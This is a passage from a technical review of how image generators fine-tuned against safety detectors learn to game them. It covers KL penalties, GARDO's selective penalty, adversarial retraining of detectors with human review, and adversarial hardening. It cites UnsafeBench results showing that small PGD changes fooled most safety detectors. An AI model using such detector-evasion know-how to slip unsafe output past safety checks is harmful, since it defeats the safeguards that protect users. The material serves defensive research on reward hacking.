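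In another example, fine-tuning removed a bad habit of the reference model that a stronger penalty might have preserved. For the prompt "Four roses", the original generator tended to draw whiskey, because a brand has that name. After fine-tuning it drew flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. At the weights used in the main experiments, that gain of 1.64 would offset the penalty for 1,640 nats of drift, so the penalty was far too weak to prevent the change. A developer could presumably remove unsafe habits just as easily with a penalty this weak, but it would also do little to stop the generator from learning new ones that raised the reward.

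Black and colleagues then trained on the same four main prompts with DDPO and no KL penalty, and reported higher scores than DPOK in every case. This is a weak test of the penalty because they also used a learning rate 30 times higher and trained one generator on all four prompts, while Fan and colleagues trained a separate generator for each. The comparison also stops at 20,000 reward queries, the only point for which DPOK's scores were available. The unpenalised method was ahead at that point, but 20,000 queries is close to the 25,000 by which the drop in aesthetic score described earlier had appeared.

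Deng and colleagues provide better early evidence, because they varied the strength of the penalty within one method. PRDP, short for proximal reward difference prediction, turns the odds formula for the ideal generator into a training target. The generator makes two images, $a$ and $b$, from the same prompt, and training adjusts the weights until

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(a)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(b)}{p_{\text{ref}}(b)} = \frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

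Here $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the probabilities of the whole denoising paths for images $a$ and $b$. If $a$ earns a higher reward than $b$, its probability should rise relative to $b$'s by the amount the formula gives. A larger $\beta$ makes that amount smaller.

One test for gaming used a reward with an obvious gap, an aesthetic predictor that scores the picture without considering the prompt, so a beautiful picture of the wrong animal scores as well as one of the right animal. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was fine-tuned on the names of 45 common animals for 250 rounds, with 512 images scored in each. DDPO, which had no penalty, ended up producing similar images for every prompt. PRDP with a weak penalty ($\beta$ = 0.1) failed in the same way and reached an even higher aesthetic score. With a stronger penalty ($\beta$ = 10), PRDP's pictures were more attractive than the original generator's and still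 showed the animals named in the prompts. Scores from two preference models that consider the prompt and were not used in training confirmed this.

In this experiment, the weak penalty gave no protection, but a penalty 100 times stronger prevented the failure. The corresponding failure in safety training would be a generator that produces the same harmless picture for every prompt.

Deng and colleagues also report a training failure that could be mistaken for reward gaming. When they trained a model with DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts, it produced irrelevant images and sometimes plain noise, and its reward fell below the original generator's. They traced this to reward normalisation, which relies on seeing each prompt many times, whereas each prompt came up only about five times in this run. The problem was easy to spot because their reward scored noise badly, but a safety reward might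 score noise well and make a failed run look like a success.

### The same training with and without a penalty

*GARDO* provides the clearest comparison. It fine-tuned a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with the Flow-GRPO method on two tasks. In one, the reward measured how accurately the image reproduced a piece of text. In the other, it was the GenEval score, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions. *GARDO* then generated images from 200 DrawBench prompts and scored them with models that had not supplied the reward. The scores included HPSv3, which predicts human preference, and a diversity score, which measures how much images from the same prompt differ.

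| Training | Text task: reward | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval task: reward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original generator | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every image (β = 0.01) | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| *GARDO*'s selective penalty | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

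Without a penalty, the generator learned its task but got worse at nearly everything else. Its pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds and visible artifacts. A penalty on every image prevented this damage, and HPSv3 scores ended slightly above the original generator's. However, after the same number of training steps, text accuracy improved by about a sixth less than it did without the penalty, and GenEval scores by about two fifths less.

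It is unclear whether the penalty changes what the generator learns or only slows it down. Black and colleagues cite research on language models suggesting that a KL penalty may be equivalent to stopping training early. If so, a developer could stop training sooner instead of using the penalty.

Another experiment in *GARDO* used DiffusionNFT, a training method that doesn't need the probabilities of individual denoising steps. After 400 steps, the unpenalised generator scored 0.94 on GenEval, but its HPSv3 score had fallen to 5.66. A penalised generator had reached only 0.72 on GenEval by then. After 1,200 steps it reached 0.90, with an HPSv3 score of 10.04, much higher than the unpenalised generator's at nearly the same reward. This suggests that the penalty does more than delay the gaming, though a fair test would also need the unpenalised generator's HPSv3 score when it passed 0.90 on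 GenEval.

Still, the penalty partly just delayed the decline in quality. Between steps 400 and 1,200, the penalised generator's HPSv3 score fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and its aesthetic score from 4.87 to 4.55, compared with an aesthetic score of 5.07 for the original generator. Diversity was already down to 13.87 after 400 steps, compared with 21.84 for the original generator and 11.78 for the unpenalised one. A penalty that preserved almost all the diversity under Flow-GRPO preserved little of it under DiffusionNFT, so developers can't assume that a setting that works with one training method will work with another.

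The same researchers tested a precaution with a much smaller downside, leaving out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Without the reference-model penalty, this lowered text accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.92, while raising the HPSv3 score from 8.11 to 8.32 and diversity from 18.15 to 19.37. These gains are small, and the generator remained worse than the original on both measures. They may matter more with graded safety scores, because the division magnifies tiny differences between images that all score close to the maximum.

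### Penalising only the suspicious images

*GARDO* observes that penalizing every image also holds back images that deserve their reward. Its selective penalty targets images whose main reward seems suspiciously high.

For each prompt, the generator makes 24 images. The main reward model scores them, and so do two auxiliary models, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. The method turns every score into a win rate, the share of other images in the batch that score lower on the same model. This avoids comparing scores on different scales, which was a difficulty with worst-case ensembles. The uncertainty of an image is its win rate on the main reward minus its average win rate on the auxiliary models:

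$$U(x) = w_{\text{main}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_{\text{aux 1}}(x) + w_{\text{aux 2}}(x)\big)$$

An image that beats 95% of the batch on text accuracy, but only 10% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward, has an uncertainty of 0.80. Training applies the KL penalty only to the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty. That share rises by a tenth whenever the average uncertainty exceeds its highest value over the previous 20 rounds, and falls by a tenth when the average drops below its lowest. In practice, the share stayed near 10%.

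The method also replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator at least every 100 updates, and sooner if the divergence passes a set limit. Another change increases the advantage of good images that look unlike the others in their group, as judged by a separate vision model. Bad images get no such bonus, so the generator can't gain from making them unusual.

On both tasks, the selective penalty matched the reward of training with no penalty and avoided most of the damage. But its advantage is smaller than it first looks, because two of the five image scores that the researchers present as unseen metrics, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, are also used to choose which images to penalise. Its faster progress also came with some loss of quality. On HPSv3, which was not used in training, the selective penalty did worse than the ordinary penalty on both tasks, and on GenEval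 it scored below the original generator. PickScore, another preference model kept out of training, gave the same order on GenEval, with 22.34 for the selective penalty, 22.40 for the original generator and 22.5 for the ordinary penalty.

The high diversity on the GenEval task comes mostly from the bonus for unusual images. Without that bonus, diversity was 19.98 instead of 24.95. The published comparisons don't separate the selective penalty from the refreshed reference, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

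A counting test gives the fullest picture of what the ordinary penalty costs as it gets stronger. The researchers trained generators to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten or eleven, which the original generator almost never managed:

| Training | Accuracy, trained counts | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original generator | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
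| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| *GARDO* | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The weaker of the two ordinary penalties lowered scores by 21 points on the counts used in training but barely lowered them on new counts. Some of what it kept the generator from learning may have applied only to the training prompts. The stronger penalty lowered scores substantially on both.

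The researchers count the success with ten objects as a new ability that was practically absent from the reference model. In safety training, the same freedom has a drawback. The reference model also hardly ever produced induced misses, and a method designed to help a generator find rare, high-reward images could help it find induced misses too.

### Would the selective penalty work with safety detectors?

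A developer could use one safety detector as the main reward and two others as the auxiliary models. An image that the main detector rates as very safe and the others rate as unsafe would have high uncertainty and receive the penalty. The method would still work if the main detector gave only a pass or fail and every image passed. No image would beat another, so all the main win rates would be zero, and the method would pick out the images that the auxiliary detectors rated lowest.

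The selective penalty can fail when all three detectors make the same mistake. If they all missed the nudity in a painting, its win rates would all be high and its uncertainty near zero, so it would probably escape the penalty. An ordinary penalty would still apply, because it depends on how far the generator has moved from the reference model, not on the detectors' outputs. The selective version removes that protection for roughly nine images in ten.

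Pulling a suspicious image towards the reference model also may not make it safer. In the text task, the reference model produced decent images, so moving back towards it repaired the damage, but on an unsafe prompt the reference model is itself the source of the unsafe content. When the detectors disagree, lowering the reward may work better than strengthening the reference-model penalty.

*GARDO* reports one experiment that used auxiliary scores as part of the reward. When text accuracy made up 80% of the reward and the two auxiliary models supplied 10% each, the generator was much slower to learn to render text. This result may not carry over to harm detectors, because text accuracy and beauty are different goals, while detectors that look for the same kind of harm should conflict less.

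### What a refreshed reference can carry forward

If the generator has begun to game the reward when the reference is refreshed, the new reference will also tend to produce gamed images. The penalty then no longer counts those images as drift, and it would instead penalize an update that removed them.

Refreshing the reference model during training weakens the penalty on gaming, as an invented example shows. Suppose the original generator makes a certain kind of unsafe image once in a million tries, training raises its share to one in ten, and all other images keep their relative proportions. The divergence from the original generator is then 1.06 nats, and the penalty applies for as long as the model keeps making those images. If the developer instead replaces the reference with the current model after every tenfold increase, the divergence returns to zero each time, and the divergences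 from the five stages add up to only 0.16 nats.

Image quality and diversity may have been declining slowly in the *GARDO* text task. Between 600 and 1,400 steps, text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, ImageReward from 0.92 to 0.87 and diversity from 21.60 to 21.03. These changes are small, and the researchers didn't test whether the same thing would have happened with a fixed reference over the longer run. A slow decline would hardly matter for a text-rendering model, but for a safety model it could mean a growing share of unsafe images that the detector passes while the reward keeps improving.

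The simplest precaution is to keep the original generator as a second, permanent reference with a weak penalty, though this brings back some of the pull towards unsafe images. Alternatively, the developer could have people check a sample of the images that pass before adopting each new reference. *GARDO* refreshes its reference automatically, about 20 times or more in a run of 2,000 steps. Checking 300 images each time would require people to review at least 6,000 or so, so a safety version would probably have to refresh much less often and accept slower training.

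## Can the detector be retrained on the generator's own evasive images?

The human checks suggested for a refreshed reference model would also find unsafe images that the detector missed. A developer can add those images to the detector's training data so it learns to flag them and stops rewarding the generator for making them. Repeating this throughout fine-tuning is called adversarial retraining. Unlike a fixed ensemble, it can respond to induced misses, because each round uses samples from the current generator.

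The experiments closest to this idea trained image generators for attractiveness, language models for helpfulness or reasoning, and a music model for harmony. None of them used a safety detector.

### The loop

For a safety detector, one round would go like this:

1. Fine-tune the generator against the current detector for a set number of updates, then pause.
2. Generate new images from the training prompts and keep the ones that the detector passes.
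3. Have a judge that doesn't depend on the detector, usually a group of people, sort these into safe and unsafe.
4. Add both groups to the detector's training data with the judge's labels.
5. Update the detector, check it on a fixed set of human-labelled images, and resume fine-tuning.

In the 100-image example, the first detector passed 35 safe images and 5 unsafe ones. Suppose the updated detector catches four of those five without adding false alarms. If the generator keeps the original odds among passing images, it now makes 35 safe images for every unsafe one, so 2.8% of its output is unsafe instead of 12.5%. If it instead starts producing a new kind of unsafe image that the detector misses, the next sample of passing images will probably contain some examples.

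### Why a GAN needs no human labels

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also trains two networks against each other. One generates images from random noise $z$. The other, called the discriminator, estimates the probability $D(x)$ that an image is real. They pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{real}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

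The discriminator increases their shared objective by scoring real images high and generated ones low. The generator reduces it by making images that the discriminator scores as real.

The training program can label images for the discriminator automatically because it tracks where each one came from. It can produce as many labelled examples as needed and update the discriminator after every batch. An image's origin doesn't show whether it is unsafe, so the labels for step 3 of the safety loop can't be produced this way.

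### Adv-GRPO

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-GRPO, which combines a GAN-style discriminator with GRPO to reduce reward gaming in image generation. Its main version fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore, a human-preference model, as the reward.

Training has two losses. The generator's is the usual GRPO objective, computed on groups of 16 images per prompt. The other updates PickScore itself:

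$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big[\log R(x_r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x_g}\big[\log\big(1-R(x_g)\big)\big]$$

Here $x_r$ is a reference image, $x_g$ is a generated one, and $R$ is the reward model's score, treated as a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when reference images score higher and generated images score lower, as in a GAN. Another generator, Qwen-Image, made eight reference images for each prompt.

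The program updates PickScore's weights only in rounds where the generated images score higher on average than the reference images. Mao and colleagues treat a higher score as a sign of possible gaming because they assume the reference images are good. But a generator whose images had really become better than the references would also trigger an update. According to the paper's appendix, generated images outscored the references throughout training. If that was true of the PickScore run, PickScore was updated in nearly every round.

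The updates to PickScore are small. They change only the last two layers of its image encoder, at a learning rate 60 times lower than the generator's. This presumably helps PickScore keep most of what it learned from human preferences.

Adv-GRPO raised the generator's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.78 over 1,000 training iterations, almost matching the 22.82 that Flow-GRPO reached with a fixed reward. But human evaluators comparing the two on image quality preferred Adv-GRPO 70% of the time. In this test, retraining therefore improved the pictures while keeping nearly all of the reward gain. Adding a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO lost most of that gain, with a PickScore of only 21.84. Retraining didn't remove all the damage, though. Evaluators found Adv-GRPO's pictures more attractive than the original Stable Diffusion 3's but lower in technical quality.

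It is unclear how reliable the 70% win rate is, because the paper gives two different descriptions of its human evaluation. The main text reports 12 expert evaluators, ten comparisons and 12,000 judgements, while the appendix reports 100 questions with three judgements each, or 300 in total. If those 300 were spread over ten comparisons, each comparison would have 30 judgements, and the margin of error on a 70% win rate would be about 16 points either way. With 300 judgements per comparison, it would be about 5 points.

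The paper's most striking result, an 85.3% win rate for aesthetics on a text-rendering task, is evidence for combining rewards rather than retraining them. Mao and colleagues used a fixed measure of text accuracy, which has no weights to update, and mixed it with a score for similarity to the reference images.

Another version, closer to a pure GAN, replaces PickScore with DINOv2, a vision network trained without human labels, and adds a small classifier that learns to separate reference images from generated ones. DINOv2 stays frozen, while the classifier is updated ten times for every generator update. Evaluators preferred this version to the original generator on quality, prompt-following and aesthetics, with a 72.4% win rate on aesthetics. Its text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and its GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69, although neither metric was used as the reward.

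### Why these labels don't teach safety

Mao and colleagues also replaced the reference images with anime pictures, and the same procedure moved the generator towards anime. Science-fiction pictures moved it towards science fiction. The discriminator rewards whatever distinguishes the reference images from the generated ones, so what it rewards depends entirely on the developer's choice of reference images.

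Even if a developer filled that set with safe images, the discriminator would also learn every other difference between them and the generator's images, including lighting, composition and the faint artifacts that distinguish one generator's pictures from another's. A sharp, realistic picture of a massacre could score well on all of these. Most of the generator's images would also be mislabeled for safety. After perfect compliance in the running example, 87.5% of them are safe, but all of those safe images would enter the detector's training data as bad examples. The share of wrong labels would grow as the generator improved.

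*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) measured the harm from this kind of labelling in language models. The researchers trained a reward model on worked solutions to problems while a language model learned from the reward model's scores. When they labelled all the expert solutions as good and all the language model's solutions as bad, the language model solved 31% of a set of school maths problems. When they also counted its solutions as good if the final answer matched the expert's, it solved 56%, and the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

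They then added a third kind of example, expert solutions with deliberate errors, labelled as bad. This hardly changed the number of problems solved, but the chance that a correct solution outscored an incorrect one rose from 77% to 85%, and the reward depended less on formatting.

The same precautions make sense for images. Step 4 of the loop adds both the safe and the unsafe images that passed, so that generated images appear under both labels and the detector can't succeed by recognising the generator's style. Pairs that differ only in the harmful element, like those in *AlignGuard*, would do the same job as the corrupted solutions. For example, if the unsafe images that pass are mostly painted nudes, the detector also needs harmless paintings, or it may learn to flag paintings in general. Image safety has no quick check comparable to matching the final answer. The prompt can't provide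 one, since many unsafe prompts produce harmless images.

### Adversarial examples for text reward models

If two reward models disagree strongly enough about an answer, the disagreement itself can serve as a label. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used this to find weaknesses in reward models for text. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a separate language model as an attacker, with the reward

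$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad\text{whenever}\quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

$R_1$ is the reward model under attack, $R_2$ is a second reward model, and $T(x)$ is the average score $R_1$ gives to ordinary answers to prompt $x$. The attacker receives much less reward for answers that score below $T(x)$ under $R_1$. With $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, the attacker learns to write answers that score above average under $R_1$ but very low under $R_2$.

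The researchers kept only the answers with an unusually large gap between the two scores. They paired each one with an ordinary answer, labelled the ordinary answer as better, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original training data. Then they trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the attack on it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

Nobody checked the pairs before training, but separate tests suggest that most of the labels were right. In attacks on three leading reward models, human evaluators agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in 79% to 100% of cases. Some of these answers had no punctuation, and others had gibberish in the middle. However, small disagreements between two reward models were close to useless as labels. In a simulated setting where Bukharin and colleagues knew the true quality of each answer, the correlation between quality and the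 size of the disagreement was −0.70 for the attacker's answers and only −0.05 for ordinary ones.

Language models trained on the new rewards kept improving for two to three times as many steps before they began gaming the rewards. In the simulated setting, their best result was only slightly higher than with ordinary training, so the main benefit was stability. The method needed 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to the attacker's answers being too similar. They also note that the attacker can't find an error that both reward models share.

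An image version could use two safety detectors in the same way, but the developer would have to build a generator specifically to make unsafe images that pass, and guard it as carefully as the images. The loop described earlier avoids this by using only the evasive images that the generator produces in ordinary training, though it will find fewer.

### Music and faster image generation

A developer can also leave the original reward unchanged and add a discriminator's score to it. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, did this with a model that plays chords while a musician plays a melody. Under a reward for harmony, such models tend to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. The added discriminator learns to separate chord sequences in a music collection from the model's own, and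 contributes the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\log\big(1-D(y)\big)$$

where $D(y)$ is its estimate that the chord sequence $y$ came from the collection. Repetitive chords now lose points for being unlike real music, while realistic chords that ignore the melody lose points for harmony.

In simulated sessions, the full method produced more varied chords than the same method without the discriminator, and harmony did not suffer. Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems and gave the full method the highest average ratings. Its lead over an earlier reinforcement learning system was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and the musicians' sense of control. But the earlier system had also trained on less music and lacked the full method's bonus for less predictable chord choices, so the ratings don't isolate the discriminator's effect.

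*RAPID³* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on a small scale with images. It trained small networks to choose computational shortcuts for a frozen image generator, with ImageReward as the main reward. A discriminator compared pictures made with shortcuts against the generator's normal output, and the program could update it with new samples during training. Without the discriminator, the ImageReward score was higher (0.961 against 0.957), but a separate preference score was lower (27.72 against 28.07). Both differences are small, and the networks could only change how the generator ran, not its weights.

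In safety training, a realism discriminator would easily catch degenerate images such as noise and grey rectangles. It would do little about induced misses, which can look realistic. Zhao's version would have a further drawback, because the original generator's normal output includes unsafe images.

### Lag, forgetting and cycling

If a detector gets too few updates, the generator keeps exploiting weaknesses that a newer version would have fixed. Fanconi and colleagues therefore trained their reward model for 250 steps before the main run, then updated it three times for every update of the language model. Extra updates only help if there are fresh labels to learn from. Their program could label a solution instantly by comparing final answers, but a team of reviewers may need days. Pausing the generator while they work removes the lag but makes the run longer. A developer who trains by backpropagation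 would have to pause more often, because that method raises rewards much faster.

Wu and colleagues had to guard against the opposite problem, a discriminator that improves too quickly. It then gives everything the model produces a low score, which leaves the model with nothing to learn from. Every update also changes the reward the model is trained to raise. After a short warm-up, they updated the discriminator only when the average reward it had recently given rose above 1.0, which corresponds to rating the model's chords as about 63% likely to be real.

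An accurate safety detector is less likely to cause this problem, because a generator can always earn a high score by making safe images. The risk returns if the detector has learned to recognise the generator's style, or if every image in a group is flagged.

A detector updated only on the latest evasive images may also lose its ability to catch earlier ones. The usual remedy is a replay buffer, a store of older examples mixed into each update. Fanconi and colleagues kept the 50 most recent batches. For safety, it would be better to keep every confirmed miss, since there are few of them and an old evasion could return much later. Bukharin and colleagues retrain from scratch on all the data so far, which also prevents this forgetting but takes more compute.

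If a detector does forget, training can repeat the same failures. Suppose the generator first produces painted nudes that the detector misses, and the detector learns to catch them. The generator then moves on to another kind of image that the detector misses. The detector learns to catch that kind but forgets the paintings, and the generator starts producing them again. Each round looks like progress if the detector is tested only on the newest images. Testing every new detector on all the earlier misses before using it would reveal the problem.

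Reward clipping sets upper and lower limits on the reward, so that one extreme score can't cause a large, harmful update. Fanconi and colleagues' rewards are log-odds, which, unlike a detector score between 0 and 1, have no natural limits. Clipping still made little difference once they added the replay buffer and the extra updates. Accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% across six settings with no clear pattern, and the setting without clipping tied for best.

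None of these measures guarantees stability. In one of Fanconi and colleagues' runs, scoring every token of a solution instead of only the last one cut accuracy on the maths problems from 85.8% to 38.4%. They warn that the learned reward can rise, and the reward model's accuracy can fall towards chance, without any improvement at the task. Similarly, a safety detector may flag fewer images without the images becoming safer, so the developer still needs a held-out detector or human reviewers to measure the result. If the held-out detector is also used to label images for the training loop, it is no longer held out, because its mistakes reach the generator through the reward.

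### When the judge misses the same images

A judge that shares the detector's blind spots reinforces the detector's mistakes. If the judge in the running example is a second detector whose misses have a correlation of 0.53 with the first detector's, it misses about 7 of the 12.5 unsafe images in every 100 that pass. Step 4 adds those 7 to the training data labeled "safe", so the detector becomes more confident that such images are safe.

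The developer can reduce this risk by using an automatic judge only to find unsafe images, and having people check every image before it is labelled safe in the data. People disagree too, as the labelling of *UnsafeBench* showed, so borderline images would need several reviewers and a written definition of "unsafe".

### The cost of labelling

The number of images that people must review depends on how rare the misses are. Finding 100 evasive images takes about 800 reviews when 12.5% of passing images are unsafe, and about 10,000 when 1% are. The work therefore grows as the loop succeeds. If each update catches four fifths of the remaining misses and the generator finds no new ones, the running example develops like this:

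| Round | Unsafe share of passing images | Reviews to find 100 | Hours at 10 seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.5% | 800 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 3,600 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.57% | 17,600 | 49 |

Using three reviewers per image would triple the hours. It is also unclear whether 100 examples are enough. Adv-RM used about 1,000 pairs, and finding that many misses would multiply every figure in the table by ten.

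A second detector can reduce the reviewers' work by selecting which images they check. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images that pass the first detector are unsafe, and the second detector flags 43 of them along with 5% of the safe images. Reviewers then check 538 images to find 43 misses, or about 1,250 reviews per 100 misses instead of 10,000. But the selection is biased, because the other 57 misses never reach a reviewer. If the developer relied on this queue alone, the first detector would be retrained only on misses the second could already catch, and adding the second detector to the reward would have been simpler. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of the images that both detectors pass.

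The detector's new training images need to be varied as well as numerous. Images made from the same prompt often look alike, and Adv-RM's results got worse when it added too many similar examples. Grouping near-identical images and reviewing one or two from each group would save time and probably produce better training data.

### Reviewers and unlawful material

Collecting 100 misses means that somebody looks at 100 harmful images, however rare the misses are, and three reviewers per image make that 300 viewings. Repeated exposure to violent or sexual abuse imagery can cause lasting distress. Employers can limit hours, let people decline certain categories and provide counselling. Showing images small, blurred or in greyscale at first also helps, but reviewers may then miss a small hate symbol or a detail that decides a borderline case.

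For images of child sexual abuse, running the loop could be a crime, because step 2 creates the images, step 3 shows them to people and step 4 stores them. In the United Kingdom, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, a term that covers realistic computer-generated images. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce such material. Permission to test a model may not cover keeping its output as training data. A developer would have to confirm that the power is in force and that its authorisation covers each step.

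US federal law also prohibits possessing computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child being abused. It allows a defence for someone who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed or reported them, so someone holding a set of 100 training examples could not use it.

Without legal authority, a developer can still build a reward from detectors trained on lawful images. One detector estimates whether a picture shows a child, another whether it is sexual, and the reward is lowest when both scores are high. The developer must also exclude training prompts likely to produce such a picture, because ordinary fine-tuning generates images too. With this approach, the developer can't collect the combined detector's misses and train on them, which is the loop's main advantage.

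## Can a detector be hardened or certified against manipulation?

A program can find some of a detector's weaknesses by calculating which tiny changes to an existing image would most alter the detector's output. This requires no human reviewers or new unsafe images, and a developer can then train the detector to ignore such changes. Another approach averages the detector's outputs over many noisy copies of an image, which makes it possible to prove that no change below a certain size will reverse the result. Researchers have tested both approaches on safety detectors used as filters, but the fine-tuning experiments described below used a reward for human preference, not safety.

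### Training on the worst small change

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to change a classifier's output. Adversarial training includes such examples in the detector's training data. A program creates them by altering labeled images, and the labels stay valid because the changes are too small to affect what the images show. Adversarial retraining, described earlier, instead uses images from the generator, which a judge must label.

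The detector's weights $\phi$ solve a min-max problem:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(D_\phi(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $D_\phi$ the detector, $\ell$ the loss (a measure of how wrong the detector is) and $\delta$ the change to the image, whose size can't exceed $\epsilon$. The inner part searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The program computes how each pixel affects the loss, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and usually repeats this several times. The outer part then updates the detector's weights to lower the loss on the altered image. This update also affects which changes fool the detector, so the program has to search again for the next batch. With ten search steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

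Researchers measure the size of a change in two ways. One is the largest change to any single colour value, on a scale from 0 (minimum brightness) to 1 (maximum). The other is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adversarial training prepares a detector only for changes within the chosen size limit.

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used a variant called FARE that needs no labels at all. It fine-tunes CLIP's image network $f$ so that the embedding of an altered image stays close to the one that the original network $f_{\text{orig}}$ gave the unaltered image:

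$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \lVert f_{\text{orig}}(x) - f(x+\delta)\rVert^2\Big]$$

The hardening used training images from ImageNet, so it required no unsafe pictures. Because the embeddings change little, the hardened network can replace ordinary CLIP in systems built on CLIP. In principle that includes Q16, although anyone making the swap would need to measure Q16's accuracy again.

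### Where the detector's gradients point

When a developer trains the generator by backpropagating through the detector, the detector's gradient determines how the generator learns to change its pictures. Croce and colleagues show how much hardening can alter that gradient. They started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels until its embedding resembled that of a chosen photograph. This produced noise with ordinary CLIP, but a recognisable reconstruction of the photograph with the hardened version.

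Earlier research that Croce and colleagues cite found the same effect in classifiers. Adjusting an image to raise a hardened classifier's score for a class tends to make the image look like that class. This is probably because adversarial training makes the network ignore faint patterns, so changing the score takes larger changes to the image, which more often alter what it shows.

With a hardened safety reward, the generator might have to put clothes on a nude figure rather than add an invisible pattern to it. Hardened networks also rely more on shape and less on texture than ordinary ones. In the experiment by Clark and colleagues, the generator satisfied a cat classifier by giving other animals cat-like textures. A hardened classifier might have required a cat-like body as well, though they didn't try one.

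However, a visible change doesn't always make an image safer. If the detector tends to pass painted nudity, the generator can improve an image's score by turning a nude photograph into a painting. Hardening the detector could even push the generator toward paintings more effectively, because adding faint patterns would no longer be an easier way to raise the score.

Policy gradients don't use the detector's gradient, so this benefit doesn't apply to them directly. The generator would have to produce an effective faint pattern by chance before training could reinforce it.

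### How safety detectors respond to small changes

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues compared random and calculated changes. For each detector they drew 500 correctly classified images, three times over, and changed every colour value by at most 0.01. One kind of change was random noise. The others came from three standard attacks: FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, PGD, which took up to 100, and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point at which the verdict flips. These are the shares of generated images that the detectors still classified correctly:

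| Detector | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q16 | 99.9% | 31.3% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 99.9% | 35.3% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| NSFW_Detector | 99.9% | 45.1% | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| MultiHeaded | 99.9% | 47.4% | 0.1% | 15.7% |
| NudeNet | 100% | 7.6% | 0.3% | 8.2% |
| LLaVA | 95.9% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 46.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.9% | 64.8% | 56.5% | 32.4% |

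Random noise barely affected the five conventional detectors, but PGD changes no larger than the noise fooled them on nearly every image. This suggests that a generator is much more likely to find faint patterns that fool the detector when it trains through the detector's gradients than when it trains on scores alone. We can't predict from the table how often that would happen in fine-tuning, because the attacks computed a separate pattern for each picture, while a generator would have to learn weights that produce suitable patterns across many pictures.

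The paper's average scores overstate the detectors' robustness because they include the random-noise test. On generated images, NudeNet averages 29% with that test included, but only about 5% over the three attacks alone. LLaVA's average drops from 67% to 57%.

Most of the detectors were easier to fool on generated images than on real-world ones. Qu and colleagues link this to the detectors' lower confidence on generated images, which puts them closer to the point where the verdict changes. MultiHeaded's robustness fell the most, from an average of 50.7% on real-world images to 40.8% on generated ones. It was the only conventional detector known to have trained on generated images, so such training is not enough to make a detector robust on them.

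The researchers then built their own detector, PerspectiveVision, by fine-tuning LLaVA with LoRA on 80% of their labelled images. Its instructions list the kinds of content that count as unsafe. During training, the researchers varied this list and sometimes paired an unsafe image with unrelated categories, for which the correct answer was "safe". This teaches the detector to apply the definition it receives, so a developer could adapt a reward to a different policy without retraining the detector.

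On the 20% of images held back from training, PerspectiveVision's F1 was 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. That comparison favours PerspectiveVision because it was trained on images from the same collection, labelled by the same people. On five outside collections, the paper reports averages of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision and 0.830 for GPT-4V, but its scores for the individual collections average 0.81 and 0.79. By either average, PerspectiveVision, which is openly available, did at least as well as GPT-4V.

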